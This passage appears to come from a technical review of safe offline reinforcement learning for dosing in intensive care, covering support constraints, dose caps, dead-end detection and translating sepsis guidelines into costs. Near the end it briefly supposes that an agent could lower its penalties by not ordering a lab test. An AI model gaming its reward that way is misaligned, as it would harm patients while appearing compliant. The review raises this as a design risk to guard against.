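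Strict CQL reproduced the doctors' inertia, stepping up treatment slightly less often than they did. Resampling doubled how often it stepped up treatment but also increased violations of the age rule from 1.3% to 6.9%. The resulting 93.1% compliance rate is close to chance, because each rule forbids one of 13 options and an agent choosing at random would comply 92.3% of the time. DDQN's compliance with the four rules ranged from 88.1% to 94.3%, also close to chance.

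The resampled agent had the highest estimated reward, 5.7, compared with 3.7 for strict CQL and −6.7 for the doctors. These estimates came from off-policy evaluation, which becomes less reliable as a policy moves away from the records, so they don't establish whether the extra treatment would have helped.

### Limiting unsupported states as well as doses

BCQ and CQL evaluate each dose against the patient's current state, so a policy can still drift gradually away from the records. For example, a little extra fluid every four hours may be normal each time but add up to a total that few recorded patients received. Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), which Yan and colleagues developed for sepsis, addresses this by limiting how often a policy reaches state-action pairs that the records don't support.

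The method begins with a classifier that labels each pair of patient measurements and doses as supported or unsupported by the records. In the theoretical version, the classifier is a polynomial *q*, and a pair is supported if *q* ≤ 1. Training minimizes the size of the supported region while leaving out no more than a chosen fraction of the recorded pairs. This was too slow for large datasets, so the experiments used a kernel density estimate, which measures how many recorded pairs lie close to a given one. The team set the density threshold so that a chosen fraction of the recorded pairs fell below it.

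The second component is an estimated patient model. Given a state and a dose, it finds the most similar cases in the records and uses what happened to them to predict the next state. The agent practises on this model, so it can try long treatment sequences without a real patient.

OGSRL then treats the problem as a CMDP, with separate cost budgets for unsupported pairs and for physiological harm:

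$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^\pi\le\bar c_g \quad\text{and}\quad V_{c_j}^\pi\le\bar c_j \;\text{ for each harm } j$$

*V*<sub>r</sub> is the expected total reward, *V*<sub>g</sub> is the expected discounted number of unsupported pairs, and *V*<sub>c<sub>j</sub></sub> is the expected total of harm *j*. In the sepsis study, the harms were oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The support budget applies even when the model predicts a good result, because that prediction may be wrong. Harm from treatments that clinicians often gave still counts towards the harm budgets. Constrained policy optimisation, an existing algorithm, searches for the policy with the highest reward within all the budgets.

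### What the guarantee assumes

Yan and colleagues state that a policy within the support budget will stay in the supported region for the first *H* steps with probability at least 1 − δ − β, where δ is the chance that the classifier's region is wrong and β is the chance that the policy leaves it. In a further theorem, they state that the policy will also be safe and close to the best policy the data support.

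These results assume that recorded pairs have a smooth density that never falls below some minimum inside the supported region, which the team calls a strong assumption. They also require the discount factor to be close to 1 and the horizon *H* to be short. The appendix justifies the step from the patient model to real patients with an argument the team describes as "heuristic". The results apply to the polynomial classifier, which the experiments did not use.

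The amount of data needed is another obstacle. One error term in the theorem depends on *Nh*<sup>28</sup>, where *N* is the number of records and *h* is the width over which the model averages similar cases. The exponent comes from counting the 13 patient variables twice and the two doses once. If a developer halves *h* to make the model more precise, they need 2<sup>28</sup> (about 270 million) times as many records to keep that error term the same. The theorem therefore applies to enormous datasets and gives little assurance about a single hospital's records.

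The proof also has a gap, at least in the May 2025 preprint. It concludes that the learned region lies inside the ideal one because it is smaller, but a smaller region can still extend outside a larger one.

### The sepsis experiment

The team used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, in four-hour steps, and let the agents choose any dose of fluid and vasopressor. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score. They trained eight agents, half of them with the classifier. Five of the policies they compared are shown here:

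| Policy | Simulated deaths | Same choice as clinicians | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.32% | – | 73.5 |
| CQL | 4.86% | 78.9% | 93.3 |
| CQL with classifier | 5.53% | 90.9% | 110.3 |
| Constrained optimiser, no classifier | undefined | 0.004% | 7.7 |
| OGSRL | 1.38% | 54.9% | 111.0 |

The last two rows offer the most convincing comparison. Without the classifier, the constrained optimiser produced wildly varying doses and simulations too unstable to give a death rate. With it, the average change in vasopressor dose matched the clinicians'. OGSRL also had 49.8% fewer low-oxygen states and 19.6% fewer states with low urine output than the clinicians. Another agent with the classifier but no harm budgets reduced low urine output by 19.0%, so the urine budget may have added little.

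The headline claim of a 78% reduction in estimated mortality comes from the fall in simulated deaths from 6.32% to 1.38%. More patients survived in the patient model under OGSRL, but this does not show that the policy would prevent any deaths in a hospital.

The same kind of nearest-neighbour model predicted patients' progress in both training and testing. If it wrongly predicts that a treatment works, the agent learns to use that treatment and then gets credit for it in the test. The test simulations started from held-out patients, but the model that predicted their progress used the complete dataset. The reported uncertainty, about half a percentage point, reflects only differences between five training runs, not errors in the model.

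The model is also likely to be confounded. The researchers selected variables that change over time and correlate with the SOFA score, and the final 13 variables include neither blood pressure nor lactate. Clinicians adjust vasopressors mainly by blood pressure. A patient in shock and a patient with normal blood pressure can therefore have similar inputs, and the model may predict that the patient in shock will do well on the low dose that suited the other. The classifier lacks the same information, so it can label a dose as supported because clinicians gave it to patients whose blood pressure was very different.

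The simulations covered at most 20 steps, or 80 hours, so a patient who died on the fifth day would count as a survivor. Simulated deaths also bore little relation to the reward. CQL with the classifier earned almost the same reward as OGSRL but had four times as many deaths. One reason may be that the total reward mostly reflects patients who are already nearly well, because a fall in SOFA from 2 to 1 adds 0.5, while a fall from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.01.

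### Heart pumps and a bonus for common treatment

Much smaller datasets make support harder to judge. Some patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood, need a small pump inserted into the heart. Clinicians later wean them off it by lowering its speed in steps, from level P9 to P2. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents CORMPO, an agent trained for this task on records from 379 patients, with an average of 65.5 hours each.

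CORMPO has no support budget. It changes the reward according to how densely the records cover each pair:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\bigl(\tau-\log p(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here *p* is the estimated density, τ is a threshold on its logarithm, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The agent loses reward when log *p* is below τ and gains reward when it is above, because the bracket is then negative. If two well-supported choices differ fourfold in density, the more common one earns 1.4λ more reward, regardless of its effect on the patient. OGSRL's budget does not favor the more common of two supported choices in this way.

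A simulator trained on the patient records, which the team calls a digital twin, predicted how patients would respond. The researchers compared CORMPO with the clinicians' own decisions and four other learned policies over simulated six-hour periods:

| | Physiological reward | Abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
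| Imitation of clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| Best other method on reward | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO's physiological reward was about 30% higher than the best competing method's (28% according to the abstract). The difference of 0.157 is uncertain because the standard deviations across five training runs were 0.106 and 0.152. The policy that only imitated clinicians had twice CORMPO's weaning score, but its simulated patients fared worse.

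The abstract also claims an 82.6% improvement in clinical metrics, a figure for abrupt changes on synthetic data that the digital twin itself generated. The synthetic tests do support using a density penalty. When the team added random noise, CORMPO's reward barely changed, while the reward of a method that penalised uncertain predictions fell by 10.6%. A density measure penalises a lack of data, whereas a measure of prediction uncertainty can also penalise familiar treatments whose results naturally vary.

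Tumay and colleagues had few records of unstable patients at low pump levels, where the harm from weaning too early would appear. The twin is therefore least reliable on the question that matters most for safety. They also designed the measures of stability themselves and had not yet asked intensive-care doctors to review them. Abiomed, which makes such pumps, partly funded the work and employed one of the researchers.

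### Children on ECMO

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses records from only 78 children, totalling just over 6,000 hours. The agent decides every hour whether to raise, lower or maintain each of four settings. The reward combines physiological stability with a score for neurological injury.

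One method sorts the hourly states into 100 clusters and counts how often clinicians took each action in each cluster. An action is supported in a cluster if clinicians took it there at least 5 times (thresholds of 10 and 15 were also tested). The policy gives unsupported actions the same probability that clinicians gave them, and puts the rest on the supported action with the highest value. Suppose clinicians maintained a setting 80% of the time, raised it 15% and lowered it 5%, and only lowering is unsupported. The policy then keeps the 5% for lowering and puts 95% on whichever of the other two actions has the higher value.

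| | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent | −0.18 | 68% |
| Support threshold of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Support threshold of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Support threshold of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

With a threshold of 5, the agent disagreed with clinicians 71% less often than the unrestricted agent. It kept about a third of the unrestricted agent's apparent gain over imitation. Some of the lost gain may never have been real, since estimates are most likely to be too high for unfamiliar actions.

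Five examples are weak evidence, and because the rule counts hours rather than children, all five could come from one afternoon with one patient. Low disagreement is also easy to achieve when clinicians usually leave the settings unchanged. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues caution that neither the estimated value nor agreement with clinicians establishes benefit or safety.

### Whether past treatment is a safe guide

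All these methods assume that familiar treatment is safer than unfamiliar treatment, which can be wrong. In the diabetes records, the most common decision was to change nothing, even when glucose was too high, and a support rule would allow that decision at almost every visit. If most clinicians give too much of a drug, the same rule will allow the overdose and may rule out the correct dose.

A correct treatment can also be rare in the records because few patients need it. OGSRL's classifier and CORMPO's density penalty both measure how common the combination of the patient's condition and the treatment is. A high vasopressor dose may be standard in refractory shock but still appear rarely in the records because few patients get that ill. A threshold that excludes, say, the least typical 5% of recorded decisions may therefore exclude correct care for the sickest patients.

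Yan and colleagues accept that their method may prevent the discovery of better treatments. But they argue that clinicians' individual decisions are usually safe, even when the overall course of treatment could be better. On this view, an agent can improve on clinicians by combining familiar steps in a better order. Their harm budgets offer some protection where familiar steps are unsafe, but only against the harms they measure. Oxygen saturation and urine output, for example, would not show that a patient was losing blood supply to a foot.

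The main argument for these methods is that nobody can check values outside the data. In the norepinephrine example, a curve that rises to 48 points at a dose of 0.3 and then plunges fits the records as well as the straight line does. The line predicts that a dose of 1.0 will save patients and the curve predicts that it will kill them. No analysis of those records can show which prediction is correct, or distinguish a rare treatment that is right from one that is lethal. Testing the dose on patients is unacceptable when their lives depend on the current treatment, as Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues point out for children on ECMO.

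Developers have good reason not to recommend an untried dose based on a model's estimate, but that does not make the usual dose safe. A treatment has support in the records when they contain some evidence for estimating its effect. That evidence may still be confounded, or may show that the treatment does harm. Where support is missing, copying the clinicians' usual choice is also a recommendation, and the records may contain too few similar patients to justify it.

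## Blocking unsafe doses and withholding recommendations

The system can withhold a dose recommendation when the dose is plainly dangerous or the records contain too little data to judge it. Developers do this with rules that override the agent, however large the estimated benefit. They can apply a rule while the agent trains, or add it later to check the finished policy's recommendations before they reach the clinician. An agent can learn to plan around a limit only if the limit is in place during training.

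### Masks, projections, monitors and abstention

An action mask used in training changes the Bellman equation as well as the agent's list of choices, because the maximum now covers only *A*(*s′*), the doses allowed in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Each value then reflects what the patient could actually receive later. BCQ also does this, but it derives its mask from the records instead of a medical rule.

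A projection lets the agent choose any dose, then moves it to the nearest permitted one. A monitor instead replaces a forbidden dose with a fallback that the developers chose in advance, such as leaving the drip unchanged. Monitors can enforce rules for which there is no nearest permitted dose, such as a ban on a drug to which the patient is allergic. With abstention, the system recommends nothing and refers the decision to a clinician.

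| | What the agent learns about the rule | What happens when rule and policy disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mask during training | Its value estimates already include the rule | The agent takes its best permitted dose |
| Projection after training | Nothing | The system recommends the nearest permitted dose |
| Monitor after training | Nothing, unless developers train on the replacements | The system recommends the fallback |
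| Abstention | Nothing, unless developers train on the clinician's decision | The clinician decides without a recommendation |

When a rule often overrides the policy, the clinician receives many recommendations that differ from the policy's own. Zhang and Mi's filter, for example, altered about one decision in five. Evaluating the policy alone gives little information about how such a system performs, so developers have to test the policy and the filter together.

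### Propofol and ketamine for older burns patients

Propofol keeps a patient unconscious but lowers blood pressure. Ketamine, another anaesthetic, also relieves pain and can reduce the amount of propofol needed. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recommend doses of both drugs for burns patients aged 65 or over. They used 614 episodes of anaesthesia from MIMIC-IV and eICU. The reward favours a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 90 mmHg, low inflammation and low doses.

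At each step the agent can change the propofol rate by up to 15 µg/kg/min and set ketamine anywhere from 0 to 20. A projection added after training then applies these limits, all in µg/kg/min:

| | Maximum rate | Maximum change in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 100 | 20 |
| Ketamine | 20 | 5 |

Only two of the four limits, the propofol maximum and the ketamine step limit, can change a recommendation. The ketamine maximum has no effect because the agent cannot choose more than 20 of ketamine. The propofol step limit has no effect if the agent makes one decision every five minutes, because its largest propofol step is then already below 20.

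Suppose a patient is receiving 92 of propofol and 4 of ketamine, and the agent proposes raising these to 107 and 12. The projection lowers the proposed doses to 100 and 9. A clinician who sees only "100" can't tell whether the policy chose that dose or a higher one, so the display should show when a limit has changed the recommendation.

The projection can also change one of two doses that were meant to work together. If the patient is on 60 of propofol and no ketamine, the agent might propose 45 of propofol and 10 of ketamine. The projection lets propofol drop to 45 but lets ketamine rise only to 5, half the amount meant to make up for the reduced propofol. Both doses are within their limits, but the anaesthesia may be too light.

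A policy trained without the limits can also start treatment too late. Suppose surgery begins at minute 10 and the patient will need 12 of ketamine by then. A policy that could always jump straight to 12 during training may wait until minute 10. The projection then allows 5 at minute 10, 10 at minute 15 and 12 at minute 20, so the patient reaches the full rate ten minutes late. An agent trained with the limit could have learned to start with 5 at minute 0 and reach 12 by minute 10.

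Limits on how fast a dose can change can also delay safe reductions. If blood pressure collapses at a propofol rate of 100, an anaesthetist can stop the drug immediately, but the agent can lower its recommendation by only 15 every five minutes, so it would take 35 minutes to reach zero. Applying the limit only to increases would fix this for propofol, but not for vasopressors, where a sudden decrease is also dangerous.

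Yuan and colleagues tested the policies in a patient model learned from the records, not on patients:

| | Imitation of clinicians | Agent without projection | Agent with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with blood pressure in target range | 62.3% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Time with blood pressure below 65 mmHg | 18.4% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| Patients started on a vasopressor | 27.0% | 19.4% | 18.4% |
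| Average total propofol | 918 mg | 756 mg | 807 mg |
| Violations of the dose limits | – | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| "Unsafe" actions | 6.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Steps with no recommendation | – | – | 7.3% |

The projection guarantees the 0.0% violation rate, so this figure confirms that the code works but not that the doses are safe. Although no action broke a limit, 2.1% still counted as unsafe, a category the study does not define. Yuan and colleagues credit conservative Q-learning with eliminating the violations, but the agent without the projection also used conservative Q-learning and had a violation rate of 4.2%.

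They also write that this agent had the higher estimated reward on one measure, but their results show it was lower, at 1.214 against 1.289 with the projection. The agent with the projection also used 51 mg more propofol, although an upper limit should not by itself increase the amount of a drug. Slower increases in ketamine might explain some of this difference, or the two agents may have differed in other ways.

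The test may also have reused training patients, because the article calls the same 614 episodes "training" in one place and "validation" in another. The team also excluded patients who had needed more than 0.5 µg/kg/min of vasopressor for over half an hour before anaesthesia. A further fall in blood pressure would be most dangerous in these patients.

The system abstains when its confidence score falls below 2.5 out of 5. The score combines the width of the system's inflammation forecast, the number of recent measurements, and the disagreement among several estimates of a dose's value. When the system withholds a dose, it names the missing data, such as an inflammatory protein that hasn't been measured for 12 hours, and suggests a test. With one decision every five minutes, an abstention rate of 7.3% means about two withheld recommendations in a two-and-a-half-hour operation.

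That seems a tolerable burden, but the study does not compare the withheld doses with the released ones. If the withheld doses were no worse, withholding them only deprived the clinician of some advice. The cut-off of 2.5 is too low if many of the released doses were just as doubtful.

### Treatments that lead to a dead end

Dose limits require someone to know in advance which doses are dangerous. An older idea was to use data from patients who died to learn which treatments to avoid. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Its method is designed to identify treatments that lead to dead ends, not to find the best treatment.

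It trains two value networks on the same records. The first receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its value for a treatment, *Q*<sub>D</sub>, therefore runs from −1 to 0, and −*Q*<sub>D</sub> is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The second network receives +1 for recovery, and its value, *Q*<sub>R</sub>, estimates the best achievable chance of recovery. The avoidance rule uses the first:

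$$\pi(s,a)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment *a* in state *s*. If *Q*<sub>D</sub> is −0.8, at least 80% of patients given that treatment in that state will die, and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a true dead end, every treatment has a value of −1, so the rule rules out all of them, including giving no drug, and can only help before the patient reaches that state.

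For sepsis, the team replaced the rule with warning flags. A treatment gets a red flag if its *Q*<sub>D</sub> is −0.25 or lower and its *Q*<sub>R</sub> is 0.75 or lower. A patient gets a red flag if the median *Q*<sub>D</sub> and *Q*<sub>R</sub> across all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses meet the same thresholds. A red flag thus means an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, a threshold far below the 100% risk of unavoidable death.

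The researchers used data from 19,611 patients in MIMIC-III and kept 20% for testing. Among patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% of treatments 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, it classified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

Even those low false positive rates matter because far more patients survived than died. If the 48-hour figures apply to the whole test set of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. Persistent flags separated the groups better. Among patients who died, 32.6% kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

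Fatemi and colleagues also found that clinicians' treatments had worse estimated values than the five best options, and suggest that some of these choices made death more likely. Confounding could produce the same pattern. They argue against confounding on the grounds that survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores and estimated values before the first flag, but patients with similar scores and values can still differ in ways the records don't capture.

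Some of the recorded deaths followed a withdrawal of care, so a network can also learn to classify a condition as hopeless because clinicians stopped treating it. The team warned against using the flags alone to deny anyone care. They had not yet tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method by estimating the full range of possible results and averaging only the worst share of them. They report warnings 10 hours earlier on average and 20% more detection. Some of this may come from greater caution. Each patient's final score is either −1 or 0, so at a 5% risk of death, half of the worst tenth of results are deaths. The average of that tenth is −0.5, which meets a threshold of −0.25, while the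 ordinary average of −0.05 does not. With perfect estimates, the new method would flag the same patients as the old one with a stricter threshold, so any gain in telling patients apart has to come from how the networks handle imperfect data.

### Predicting when heparin will become unsafe

Dose caps and dead-end flags don't predict how an individual patient will respond over the next few hours. This matters for heparin, which prevents blood clots, because patients clear it at very different speeds. The same dose can be too low to prevent clots in one patient and high enough to cause bleeding in another. Clinicians track its effect with the aPTT, a test of how long blood takes to clot, and usually aim for 1.5 to 2.5 times the patient's normal value.

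He and Mintz (2023), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing*, fit a small model to each patient. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the heparin in the body at hour *t* and *u*<sub>t</sub> is the dose, then

$$x_{t+1}=u_{t+1}+\begin{cases}\alpha x_t & \text{if } x_t\le \dfrac{k}{1-\alpha}\\[4pt] x_t-k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At low levels the body removes a fixed fraction of the drug each hour, and at high levels it removes a fixed amount, *k*. With α = 0.707, the level halves every two hours. Another equation models the aPTT as rising in proportion to the heparin level, with a different sensitivity for each patient, and gradually returning towards normal as the drug clears.

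Every six hours, the algorithm compares several combinations of clearance rate and sensitivity with the patient's test results and weights each by how well it fits. It then picks the doses with the lowest average penalty across these combinations, up to a hard cap of 3,000 units an hour. The algorithm enforces the safe aPTT range only through this penalty, so it can still choose a dose that takes the patient outside the range.

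In simulation, the choice of penalty made a large difference to how long patients stayed in range:

| Penalty | Ten scenarios | Single best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of the range | 87.7% | 69.9% |
| Distance outside the range | 80.3% | 53.0% |
| Same penalty anywhere outside the range | 59.6% | 36.2% |

A standard protocol based on body weight kept patients in range 55.6% of the time. The best version aimed for the middle of the range, which left a margin for error. The versions that penalised only leaving the range let patients stay at its edge, where a small misjudgement could take them past it. Planning for several possible versions of the patient also worked better than planning only for the most likely one.

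But the algorithm had a big advantage in the test because the 25 simulated patients followed the same equations it assumes, and it took over only after 72 hours of recorded treatment had supplied data about them. He and Mintz prove that the doses become optimal as measurements accumulate, if the equations are right. The proof does not rule out unsafe doses in the first hours, when the algorithm has the least data about the patient.

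Their test on real aPTT results is more worrying. The model correctly identified only 13% of readings above the safe range, which carry a risk of bleeding. It classed about a third of these readings as *below* the range, where the natural response is to give more heparin. He and Mintz note that high readings were rare and that the model placed many of them near the upper limit. Even so, a system that relies on this model to avoid overdoses needs an independent check.

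### Asking an expert when the estimates disagree

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, combine several safeguards. A mask limits the starting policy to treatments that were common in its training data, and a monitor checks vital signs and drug conflicts and substitutes a conservative treatment if necessary. The system also requests expert input when the estimates from five value networks differ too much.

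For each treatment, the system divides the standard deviation of the five networks' estimates by their average. It takes the largest ratio and compresses it to a scale from 0 to 1. If the result exceeds 0.2, the system asks the expert. For example, estimates of 28, 34, 40, 46 and 52 give 0.23, so it asks. If every estimate were 60 points higher, the result would be 0.09 and the system would not ask, even though the networks would disagree by the same number of points. The system may also ask because the networks disagree about a treatment it would not have recommended. Because the networks are trained on the same data, they can also agree on the same mistake, which this check may miss.

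In this system, experts' answers go back into training, so the agent learns from the cases it is unsure about. But the system waits until it has enough uncertain cases for a varied batch before sending them to experts. This uses experts' time well during training but doesn't help a patient who needs a decision now.

All the tests were synthetic. A program simulated the expert and generated 10,000 patients with ten measurements and five treatments, which had names such as "Med A" and "Combo". Qin and colleagues report that their system queried the expert on 13.05% of steps, compared with 13.7% to 20.8% for four other methods. Every method scored a perfect 1.0 for safety with the same monitor in place, so the experiment can't show that their system was safer than the others.

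### Fixed caps and individual tolerance

Qin and colleagues list their fixed clinical thresholds as a limitation. Fixed thresholds don't account for differences between patients. He and Mintz found that some patients barely responded even to large doses of heparin, while others needed much less. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this variation into a sepsis simulator, where two patients with the same recorded state can respond differently to the same treatment. In that simulator, harm can also develop between decisions, and a rule that checks only each new dose would miss it.

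A single cap can be too high for one patient and too low for another. Yuan and colleagues' patient model predicts the least inflammation at 50 to 60 µg/kg/min of propofol and rising inflammation above 80, as blood pressure falls. Their cap of 100 µg/kg/min allows doses that the model associates with harm in a typical patient, let alone a frail one. A vasopressor cap of 0.5 µg/kg/min would block the rescue doses used in refractory shock.

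A fixed cap is useful because people can inspect and test it. A pharmacist can read "100 µg/kg/min" and object to it. A tester can submit proposals of 99, 101 and 1,000 and check every result. The cap also holds even if the value estimates are badly wrong, but it still depends on correct inputs. If someone enters 80 kg for a patient who weighs 60 kg, a propofol cap of 100 µg/kg/min allows 133 µg/kg/min at the patient's actual weight.

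A personal limit fits the patient better when its estimates are right, but the heparin model's failure to recognise most high readings shows how wrong estimates can allow too high a dose. It is sensible to use both limits and let the personal one tighten the fixed cap but never raise it. He and Mintz did much the same by keeping a 3,000-unit cap on their personalised doses. Because decision support is only advisory, a clinician can still exceed the cap for a patient who needs more. If the cap is too low, the recommendation is less useful, but the patient can still get the treatment they need as long as the clinician knows that the cap lowered the recommended dose.

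## Turning a clinical guideline into rewards and limits

Developers need a definition of unsafe treatment before they can penalise or limit it, and clinical guidelines provide part of one. For adults with sepsis, the main guideline is the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's, sponsored by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM). The latest edition, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. It is written for clinicians, who can use their judgement where the text is vague. A training algorithm needs a number for every patient at every step, so developers have to decide in advance what the guideline leaves to clinicians.

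The panel makes a strong recommendation ("we recommend") when nearly all patients in a situation should get a treatment, and a conditional one ("we suggest") when the best choice may vary with the patient's values, the circumstances or the hospital's resources. It grades the certainty of the evidence separately, so the two grades can differ. For example, the panel strongly recommends giving antibiotics for septic shock immediately, ideally within an hour, although the evidence is of very low certainty.

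### Translating two recommendations

The official online version of SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* lists 129 statements. In one, the panel recommends an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg over higher targets for adults with septic shock (strong recommendation, moderate certainty). The panel adds in a remark that clinicians cannot hold the pressure at exactly 65, so they should adjust vasopressors to keep it within a reasonable range, such as 5 mmHg either side. For patients aged 65 or over, the panel suggests a target of 60 to 65 mmHg (conditional recommendation, low certainty).

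The guideline also suggests giving patients with septic shock or hypoperfusion (too little blood reaching the tissues) at least 30 mL/kg of intravenous crystalloid, a salt solution, in the first three hours. This recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

| | Blood pressure | Initial fluid |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Mean arterial pressure, age, vasopressor dose | Fluid given so far, weight, height, time since onset |
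| Threshold | 60–70 mmHg, or 60–65 from age 65 | 30 mL/kg |
| Time window | "Initial", with no stated end | Three hours, from a start the developer must define |
| Exceptions | Patients who need a higher pressure | "Individual patient characteristics" |
| Cost | mmHg outside the range | mL/kg below the threshold |

For blood pressure, the cost in hour *t* could be

$$c_t=\max(L-m_t,\,0)+\mathbf{1}\{a_t>0\}\,\max(m_t-U,\,0)$$

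where *m*<sub>t</sub> is the pressure, *L* and *U* are the ends of the range, and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the vasopressor dose. The indicator **1** makes high pressure count only while the patient is on a vasopressor. Without it, the agent would incur a cost whenever a recovering patient's pressure rose naturally.

For fluid, the cost at the end of the third hour could be

$$c=\max\Bigl(30-\frac{F_3}{w},\,0\Bigr)$$

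where *F*<sub>3</sub> is the volume given so far in millilitres and *w* is the patient's weight in kilograms. Even the weight is uncertain. For patients with a body mass index above 30, the panel allows either "adjusted" or "ideal" weight, both of which reduce the effect of obesity on the dose. A man who weighs 100 kg and is 1.5 m tall should get 2.1 litres by adjusted weight but only about 1.4 litres by ideal weight.

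The AI Clinician's design could not represent this rule. Its four-hour steps are longer than the rule's three-hour window, and its top fluid level starts at 530 mL, so 600 mL and 2,400 mL count as the same action.

### How two faithful translations can disagree

Suppose a 50-year-old on norepinephrine could follow either of two dosing plans for four hours. The steady plan holds the pressure at 72 mmHg throughout. The uneven plan gives three hours at 66 and one at 48. A developer could score them against the 60–70 range in several ways:

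| Cost | Steady plan | Uneven plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hours outside the range | 4 | 1 |
| Total mmHg outside the range | 8 | 12 |
| Distance of the four-hour average from the range | 2 | 0 |

The uneven plan scores better than the steady one if we count hours, but worse if we add up the distances. Taking the average first hides the drop to 48. All three measures are reasonable readings of the same recommendation. Most clinicians would probably choose the steady plan, because blood flow to the organs falls once the pressure drops below about 60. A developer could penalise low pressure more than high pressure, but the guideline doesn't give a ratio.

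Experts disagree about how much fluid to give. The Surviving Sepsis panel suggests *at least* 30 mL/kg, while ESICM's own guideline suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg, although ESICM sponsors both. If the penalty is the number of mL/kg outside the suggested range, giving a patient 24 mL/kg incurs a penalty of 6 under "at least" and 0 under "up to". Giving 36 mL/kg incurs a penalty of 0 under "at least" and 6 under "up to".

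Summaries of guidelines can also differ from the official text. One in ICU Management & Practice (2026) describes initial fluid as "no longer fixed volume" and the pressure target as "at least 65 mmHg". The official text keeps the 30 mL/kg volume and favors a target of 65 mmHg over higher ones. A developer who worked from the summary would therefore write different cost functions.

Translating a guideline literally into a reward can penalise the treatment that the evidence supports. The suggestion for older patients draws on the 65 trial, which compared a blood pressure target of 60–65 mmHg with usual care in 2,463 patients aged 65 or over. The lower-target group averaged 67 mmHg and 41.0% died within 90 days, compared with 73 mmHg and 43.8% under usual care. The lower-target group's average was above the range that the panel now suggests, so a penalty for every mmHg above 65 would have counted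 against the treatment that the trial tested.

### What the guideline leaves to judgement

Prescott and colleagues warn that conditional recommendations are less likely to suit "rigid performance metrics or enforcement". Hard limits and tight cost budgets are both forms of enforcement. A smaller penalty for departing from conditional advice only partly solves the problem. If a third of patients would do better without a recommended treatment, even a small penalty for withholding it pushes the agent toward treating them, so the developer needs to know who those patients are.

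The evidence for 30 mL/kg comes from observational studies, and the panel knew of no trials that compared different initial volumes. In a study of 612 American hospitals, patients who received about 4.0 litres had a lower risk of death than those who received about 1.6 or 6.1 litres. But doctors choose the volume partly by how ill the patient looks. A developer who adds the 30 mL/kg rule to correct for confounding in the records may therefore introduce more confounding.

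Doctors may also have good reasons for exceptions that never reach the database. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that when mean arterial pressure was below 55 mmHg, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time. Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, but they were more common in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in people who otherwise seemed well. The paper also notes that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, need a higher pressure than usual.

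Other illnesses add exceptions. The panel suggests balanced crystalloids over ordinary saline for sepsis, but saline if the patient also has a traumatic brain injury. If tissues still lack blood after the first 30 mL/kg, the panel suggests either generous or restricted fluid, depending on factors such as heart failure. Separate rules for each illness don't settle what to do when the rules conflict.

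Sometimes the choice depends on what the patient values. One trial behind the 65 mmHg target compared targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg and found no difference in deaths. Among patients with chronic high blood pressure, the higher target reduced the need for kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, by 10.5 percentage points. But across the whole trial, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was more common with the higher target. One patient might accept that risk to avoid dialysis and another might not, but a reward function with fixed coefficients gives each outcome the same weight for both patients.

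Missing measurements can also make a rule unreliable. High lactate is one sign of hypoperfusion, but the record contains a value only if someone ordered the test. If the developer treats a missing value as normal, an untested patient may never trigger the fluid rule. If the developer carries the last value forward instead, the agent may rely on a result from 12 hours ago. An agent that can order tests could even reduce its penalties by not ordering one.

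### When the guideline changes

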